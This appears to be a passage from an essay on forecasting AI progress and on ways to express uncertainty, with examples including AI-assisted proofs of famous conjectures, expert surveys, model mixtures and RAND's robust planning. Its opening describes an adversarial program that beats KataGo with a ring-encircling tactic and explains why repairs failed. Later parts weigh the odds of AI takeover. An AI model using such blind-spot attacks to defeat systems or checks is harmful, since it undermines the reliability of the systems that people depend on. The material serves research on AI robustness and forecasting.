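KataGo, a freely available successor to AlphaGo, is far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it.

The attacking program lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without retraining. People can learn it too. In 2023 one of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a program based on KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

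The flaw has been hard to fix. KataGo's developers trained it on games that used the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted. Members of the group later tried three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the old attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

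The attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and amateurs beat the attacking program. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle. The attacking program's 97% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 600 points, which would make it the best Go player in the world. A rating predicts results well only if the players' strengths and weaknesses are of the usual kinds.

So we can predict that the stronger side will win only if its opponent hasn't found a blind spot. Someone who gave KataGo a 99% chance in every game would have been well calibrated for years, because hardly anyone was looking for a blind spot. Wang and colleagues found one by training a program against KataGo over a very large number of games, which they could lose without consequence. People could not practise like that against a superintelligence that was already acting in the world. Its developers might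 be able to before releasing it, but the failed repairs to KataGo suggest that they could find a weakness and still be unable to control it.

### A proof that computers checked first

Mathematics changed much faster than chess or Go. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the start to May 2026, when an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that on 6 October the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems, then withdrew three and revised 14 within a day. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859.

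Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that Lean's library states the hypothesis correctly, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accept the proof. Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true before anybody understood why.

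This is close to what Vinge meant by progress becoming "less understandable". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions of the argument in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Some of OpenAI's October papers are much shorter but no easier to read. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), one mathematician told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of them in the bin.

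Hanson's reply to Vinge, that people can follow ideas they could not have found, also has some support. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through that proof within two weeks. Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis soon, but according to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas will take years.

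Even the method was partly foreseen. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected. Alpöge says his work with Claude began by combining two quite different ideas, which roughly matches Tao's forecast. The forecast was broad enough to fit many possible proofs, but it was sensible, since nobody could have predicted the details.

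### What forecasters had expected

People had been recording forecasts of a Riemann proof for years. Metaculus listed its estimate beside a related question from casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*, and later beside one from isinlor (2020) about the next Millennium problem. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, gives the last estimate before the announcement and Tao's own guess. There was also a small market with play money, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*

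| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 65 people on Metaculus | Median April 2044, with a 25% chance before June 2030 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | December 2059 |
| February 2026 | Play-money traders | 75% chance of no proof by 2028 |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | About 2050 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | 2035 |

Every central estimate was too late, most by decades, but this doesn't show that all the forecasters were overconfident. The July 2025 group gave a 25% chance that the proof would come in the five years before June 2030. Spread evenly, that is about 7% for the months before the proof came, so the result was surprising but well within what they allowed for. The estimates also came from few people, many of whom rarely update their figures. This may be why the median moved 15 years later in four months and then 24 years earlier in the next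 twelve.

Superforecasters did not do much better. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If the question counts Alpöge's proof, their logarithmic score will be 2.3. The proof may not count, because nobody has yet received a prize for any of this work, as *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports. Claude was further off, with a score of 7.6. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Claude, asked about a 40-day window, gave the proof a 0.05% chance and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later recognised that it should have taken the question itself as a hint.

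Some forecasts did well. In Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, forecasters gave a 92% chance that any proof this century would show the hypothesis to be true. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question posed by clearthis and Caracoa, they gave AI a 1% chance of doing so before July 2025, and it didn't. The best forecast of a date came from an interested party, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Press reports suggested the problem was Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI solved about twenty months after his statement.

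Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that this remark influenced his forecast most, which was twice the panel's median for 2030. He had also considered a base rate. The seven problems had stood for about a century each on average, and people had solved one, a rate of one solution per roughly 700 years of waiting. At that rate, with six problems left, the chance of a solution in any one year would be just under 1%, and the chance of two in the same year would be about one in 27,000. Two were solved between September and November.

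This is the clearest case so far of a long record no longer being a good guide to progress once machines took over the research. The base rate reflected only how fast people solve such problems. Forecasters who followed AI's results in mathematics, or listened to the people building it, had reason to expect faster progress, but even they had conflicting evidence. In August, three months before the proof, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem.

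Forecasters may now overcorrect. Mowshowitz reports that within a week of the announcement, a market's probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP, probably the most famous open problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The odds rose about 19-fold, which would be justified if the news were about 19 times as likely when the problem will be settled by then as when it won't. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but considers the jump an overreaction.

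### What becomes of mathematicians

Few forecasts about the mathematics profession have been recorded, and few of those can be scored. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* can be. It asks about the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and its 29 forecasters gave a median date of May 2030. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet in March 2025 against AI being able to write a paper worthy of a top journal, and he had conceded by August 2026. But both forecasts are about papers, so they wouldn't help a student decide whether to become a mathematician.

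Andrew Sutherland of MIT made the boldest forecast about jobs. Häggström quotes him as saying in 2024 that if an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". When the proof came, Sutherland was among the first to compile it and called it a historic moment. His warning had no date, and two weeks is too short a time to judge it. Häggström, himself a mathematician, writes that the profession is in shock and that nobody knows what will be left for people to do.

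Mathematicians might still have the job of explaining what machines have proved. Williams expects them to spend months searching the 17 million lines of Lean for insights into how the proof works. But if AI also becomes better at explaining proofs, mathematicians may not keep this job.

Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that a mathematician compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to Deep Blue's victory. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people still want to see a human champion but don't need a human to prove a theorem again. As djbinder (2026) observes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Go professionals can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem stays proved. The history of teams of humans and chess engines may be more relevant. Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October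 results came from a single prompt, so expert guidance still helped with the hardest problem. In chess, human guidance gave teams an advantage only until the engines improved further.

### From checkable problems to the rest of the world

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Yudkowsky now treats the Riemann proof as the long-expected warning of dangerous AI. Williams replies that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding.

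Hofstadter's mistake is a reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence for Williams than it seems, because Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine, while Claude also writes software and helps with AI research. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything developers can test conclusively, including parts of improving AI. Häggström agrees that skill in mathematics has much in common with skill in AI research.

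A program can play millions of games of chess or Go, or attempt a mathematical proof thousands of times, and learn at once whether each attempt succeeded. Much software work can be tested the same way, so forecasters have good reason to expect AI to far surpass people there too. The case is weaker for work whose results take years to appear, such as drug trials, or whose success people dispute, such as economic policy. METR's finding that models do worse on tasks requiring judgement fits this pattern, although that weakness, observed in 2026, may not last.

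The evidence is weakest on contests between AI and people. Chess players have some idea how much an extra rook helps against a stronger opponent, because they have played many games with one side missing a rook. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much controlling the power stations, the factories and the army would help people against an AI, and nobody knows how many blind spots like KataGo's the AI would have. A forecaster can learn from chess that a large enough advantage wins, but she cannot apply to these contests the 99% that the Elo formula gives for a lead of 800 points.

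## Ways to state confidence in a long-range forecast

A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 50% chance by 2040 has not told the reader how much evidence she has. She can tell the reader more in several ways, most of which come from fields other than AI.

### Distributions and the wording of the question

A forecaster who names one year usually means the year by which she gives the event a 50% chance. Two people who both say 2047 may disagree widely about how likely the event is in the next five years. A full distribution, which gives a probability for every year, would show the difference.

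*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. For each milestone, respondents gave three years, each paired with a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. On average, respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

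The 69-year gap is strange because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Both questions also asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and two more occupations, which may have made respondents think of obstacles to automation. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instructions. The gap exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys as well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers put the 50% date for automating all jobs 122 years away.

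A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. The other half gave the chance of it happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date for machines able to do every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast since the 2022 survey. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers, so the published date of 2047 combines both.

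The answers also conflict with each other. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, by about 2050, 27 years away. That is three years after their 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task, presumably including mathematics. (OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about three years after the survey.) A forecaster can check her own views for such conflicts by answering a question in several forms. If she gives 2045 as her 50% date for an event, but only a 30% chance that it happens by 2045, she hasn't settled on a distribution.

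Even a full distribution may include claims that no respondent made. The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted always rise to 100% eventually, so they cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks machines may never do every job. The 2116 date is also far beyond the 50 years that many of the questions covered, so it depends partly on the shape of the curve. Readers can mistake the margin of error around the average opinion for uncertainty about the future. That margin shrank between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more.

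A distribution of dates for when machines might surpass people leaves out what the machines would do next, which may matter more than the date. The respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity" would continue without major disruption, but people may be doing little of the science by the 2040s.

### Mixing models

Error bars on a trend cover the possibility of bad luck but not the possibility that the trend is the wrong model. A forecaster can allow for this by using several models and weighting them by how likely she thinks each is to be right. Suppose she considers three models of when someone will build a superintelligence:

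| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress runs away | 20% | 60% | 95% | 98% |
| Present trends continue | 50% | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Improvements get much harder to find | 30% | 2% | 15% | 35% |
| Weighted mixture | | 23% | 59% | 75% |

For 2040, the calculation is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.585

The mixture leaves her much less certain than her favourite model, the trend, would on its own. She now gives a 25% chance that there will be no superintelligence by the end of 2050, instead of 10%.

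She can also work out in advance how news should change her forecast. If 2030 passes without a superintelligence, the runaway model's weight falls from 20% to 10%, because this outcome had only a 40% chance under that model. The slowest model's weight rises from 30% to 38%, and the probability she assigns to a superintelligence by 2040 falls from 59% to 46%. If she would not revise her forecast that much, the weights do not describe what she believes.

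When a long-range forecast combines several models, the weights given to them are its weak point. Weather forecasters can weight their models by past accuracy because they get new results every day. A technology forecaster has to rely mostly on judgement, because early data barely distinguish runaway progress from slowing progress. She may also have left out the right model altogether.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

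Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for cases where the whole argument behind a forecast may be wrong:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

X is the event, and A means that the argument is sound. A calculation can give only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1%. Then

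P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

The risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the answer would be almost the same if the report had called the catastrophe impossible. (In their own example, Ord and colleagues put the risk given a flaw at 1 in 1,000, which makes the total about one in a million.)

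The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the top journals do. About 1–2% of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though a mistake can kill. The flaw may also be in the theory rather than the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity produces heat inside it.

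Physicists calculated that a particle collider at Brookhaven had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Their argument had around thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still found that the risk was tiny.

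A second, independent argument greatly strengthens a forecast. If two independent arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But it is hard to make arguments truly independent. For example, AI forecasts based on computing power, benchmarks and expert opinion are related, because experts read benchmark results, and benchmark scores rise partly because computing power does.

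The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose the chance of being killed by AI is 99.5%, as Yudkowsky estimates, if his argument is sound, and 10% if it isn't. With a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 82%. Ord and colleagues write that the correction matters little for moderate probabilities, which is true when the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000. But arguments about superintelligence are much less secure than particle physics, and if the chance of a flaw is 20% or 30%, even a moderate estimate can change a lot.

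The hardest figure to supply is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, because the forecaster has to estimate it without the argument. She can sometimes avoid this by working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, which was then about to start. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths out of the 6.5 billion people then alive, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume so low a figure without a further argument. People who disagree about the true figure may still agree on whether it is above or below such a limit.

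### Separating likelihood from evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, has two scales for certainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines a likelihood scale on which "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "about as likely as not" 33–66%. The other scale, which does not express probability, rates confidence in the finding itself from "very low" to "very high". An author team chooses the level by judging how much good evidence there is and how far experts and different lines of evidence agree.

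Under the guidance, the teams should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If they know too little about how something works, they should describe only the evidence and agreement, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement", without giving a likelihood or a level of confidence. In general, they should state a probability only if their confidence in it is high or very high. They should also explain how they reached their judgement.

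Under these rules, a panel on superintelligence would probably publish no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to governments acting on probabilities that lack evidence, might be content with that. But a government still has to decide what to do, and if the panel gives no number, officials will use their own guesses, which may be worse than the panel's and which nobody can check. Publishing the number and stating plainly that the evidence for it is weak would be more useful.

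Agreement among forecasters can also be misleading. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve after 2022. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that each member write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of the system. Both warnings apply to AI forecasting, where many forecasters know one another and nobody has yet seen the system they are forecasting.

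The words on the likelihood scale are very broad. "Likely" covers both 70% and 99%, though those two forecasts would receive very different Brier scores. According to the guidance, a range such as 90–95%, or a full distribution, is preferable when authors have enough information to give one.

### Ranges of probabilities

Some philosophers think a person with weak evidence should hold a set of probabilities, one for each reasonable way of weighing the evidence, rather than a single probability. This view is called imprecise probability. In the example of the three models, the forecaster might think any weight from 10% to 30% is reasonable for the runaway model and any weight from 20% to 50% for the slowest one, with the rest going to the trend. Her probability for a superintelligence by 2040 would then range from 45% to 67%.

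A range of probabilities is different from a range of dates. A forecaster who gives 80% confidence to the years 2030 to 2060 has stated a single probability, and the range covers when the event might happen. A range of probabilities shows how far the evidence is from determining a single probability.

The usual objection is that a wide range may guide no decision. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion to halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The spending is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, because half of 2% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. With a range of 5% to 30%, the answer is clearly to spend. MacAskill's range for an AI takeover was 1% to 40%, which includes 2%, so it would support neither choice. (A real takeover could of course cost far more than $1 trillion, which would lower the threshold.)

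A common rule for decisions with imprecise probabilities is to rule out an option only if another does better on every probability in the range. Under this rule, the government may spend or not. New evidence may not settle the choice. If it moves the range from 1–40% to 1.5–45%, the range still includes the break-even probability of 2%, so both options remain open. Someone with a single probability of exactly 2% would start spending as soon as any evidence raised it.

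Defenders of ranges reply that people ought to respond this way when they don't know. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, a government can choose on other grounds, such as a duty to protect its citizens, without pretending to know that the risk is 3%. Critics answer that the government must either spend or not, and that by spending it acts as though the risk were above 2%. This doesn't follow if it had another reason to spend. It is harder to answer the related complaint that the ends of the range are guesses too, and that a small change in them can change whether the government has to spend. If the lower end were 2.1%, it would have to, but at 1.9% it could choose either way.

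Forecasters can also use ranges to avoid being wrong. The usual scoring rules grade a single number, so a range can't be scored until someone picks a number from it. A forecaster who puts the risk between 0 and 100% can't be wrong, but she gives readers no information. A range is most useful when the forecaster explains what would move her estimate to each end, as the forecaster with three models can.

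### Conditional forecasts

The expert panel gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Conditional forecasts like these separate disagreements about the pace of AI from disagreements about its dangers. Sarma and colleagues, at the American research organisation RAND, recommend them to governments because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

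But a pair of conditional forecasts does not necessarily show what a policy would do. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments were more likely to impose them when many people were dying. A forecaster might therefore expect more deaths if there is a mandate than if there isn't, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

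The same could happen with a pause in AI development. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will prove dangerous, with alarming accidents that make governments 50% likely to pause. Otherwise, governments are only 5% likely to pause. A pause halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if it isn't.

| | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
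|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional forecast | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| Forecast for a pause imposed or ruled out now, whatever happens | 2.4% | 4.8% |

The ordinary forecasts make the pause look harmful because most pauses happen in the dangerous case. The second row removes this effect by keeping the chance of danger at 20% in both columns. Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if a government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged at that moment.

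Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government rejected, so at least one of each such pair can never be answered. Conditions about superintelligence may also be too vague to use. For example, "if people keep control of it" could cover anything from a machine that obeys every order to one that hasn't disobeyed yet.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Karger and colleagues developed reciprocal scoring for questions that will never have an answer, or won't have one for decades. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median forecast, and those who come closest win prizes. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, her best strategy is to look for the truth herself.

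The method depends on that expectation. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody could gain by changing her answer alone. Karger and colleagues argue that if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the serious modelling regardless, and that careful work leads to the same answer, the others have to do it too.

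Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all with answers in less than a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for good Brier scores, and another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. Members of the third group had an equal chance of a prize however well they did. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both were more accurate than the third group's. When the researchers scored participants' full distributions, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for Brier scores (p = 0.03).

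This is good evidence that people will try to match a panel they respect. It is weaker evidence for questions about the year 2100. The superforecasters in the experiment were competing for the best Brier scores, so they had reason to be accurate. If a question had no answer for decades, both teams could only try to match each other, and they might agree closely and both be wrong.

Reciprocal scoring may also lead a forecaster to hide what she thinks. If she believes that everyone else underestimates AI, she will do best by giving the forecast she expects from them. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to share a bias, and that large teams make private information rarer. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did share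 a bias about AI. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for it, and the few who expected rapid progress would have scored worse.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the method for judging risks to humanity's survival. They acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead, but think even such gains could save a great many lives.

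### Planning without a probability

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND start from the decision instead of the forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities to put into it or the value of the possible outcomes. They argue that a policy designed for the most likely future may fail badly in others, so they look for a robust policy, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.

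*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in southern California. In 2005 the agency made a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND ran the plan through a computer model under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and other unknowns. In nearly 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than expected. Looking for what those cases had in common, the researchers found that the plan did badly when three things happened together: rainfall fell by 10% or more, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change cut imports more than expected. Otherwise, it generally did fairly well.

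RAND next tested a version of the plan in which the agency would compare supply and demand every five years and take further action if the gap passed a preset threshold. This reduced the number of failures to about 30, even though the first steps were the same. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra recycling and storage, which failed in 25 cases. Even customers who doubted that the climate was changing could support it, because they didn't have to accept a forecast.

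The method can still involve assumptions about probability. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures does not necessarily have a 60% chance of failing, because the researchers chose which futures to include. If they had included more dry ones, the plan would have failed more often. Someone who picks a plan because it fails in the fewest futures is treating those futures as about equally likely.

RAND's method also needs a model that connects actions with results. Engineers know roughly how much water a recycling plant will produce in a dry year, but nobody has a comparable model of how a safety law would affect a superintelligence. RAND's computers can run thousands of futures, but only ones that a person has described, so the tenth-century shipwright could not have used the method to foresee jet engines.

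### Scenarios and triggers for AGI

Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to AGI. They advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and not as dates to plan around. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be extremely serious. (Language models wrote most of the prose of the RAND report, while the researchers directed and checked the work.)

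Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Training officials to test AI systems is useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules in the near future make sense mainly if AGI is coming soon, so a government that adopts them should state this assumption and decide when to review it. Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing it when AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far away.

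They do not want these triggers to set off a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single event changed policy much. People argued over what each one meant and would probably do so again. This is also a reason to doubt that a trigger for reassessment would achieve much, since officials could reassess and do nothing. The water agency, by contrast, had committed itself to act if the gap passed the threshold.

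It may be hard to tell when AI has reached either trigger. If METR's recent trend continued, the time horizon would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, early in 2027. But AI would complete only half the tasks of that length, and someone could reasonably require 90%. The research trigger may be hard to check because the laboratories hold most of the data, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR found.

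The speed of AI progress is a further problem. The water agency could check its figures every five years because rainfall and population change slowly. At METR's recent rate, the time horizon would double about fourteen times in that period. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring AI much more often than once a year. They admit that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some heads of AI companies expect, it may overtake many of the preparations they describe.

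### One forecast in four forms

The forecaster with three models could report her view of superintelligence in any of these ways:

| Form | Her forecast | What it adds | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 23% by 2030, 59% by 2040 and 75% by 2050 | How the chance grows over time, in numbers that people can later score | That she guessed the weights |
| Likelihood and evidence | About as likely as not by 2040, with limited evidence and low agreement | That the forecast has a weak basis | Whether she means 35% or 65% |
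| Range of probabilities | Between 45% and 67% by 2040 | How much depends on the weights | Which end she thinks more plausible |
| Scenario with a trigger | Prepare for a superintelligence by 2030, and reassess if AI completes software projects of several weeks | What to do, and when to think again | That she gives this scenario only a 23% chance |

Under the climate panel's rules, the second row would omit the likelihood because the evidence for it is so weak. A reader who saw only the fourth row might assume the forecaster expects a superintelligence by 2030, and one who saw only the first might think she had a well-tested model.

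None of these versions allows for all three models being wrong. If she gives that a 20% chance, and in that case would put the chance of a superintelligence by 2040 at 30%, the formula from Ord and colleagues lowers her figure from 59% to 53%, which is still well inside her range. For a forecast near the middle of the scale, the correction may change little, and the reader learns more from a description of how weak the evidence is. If she had started at 99%, the same correction would have lowered her figure to 85%.
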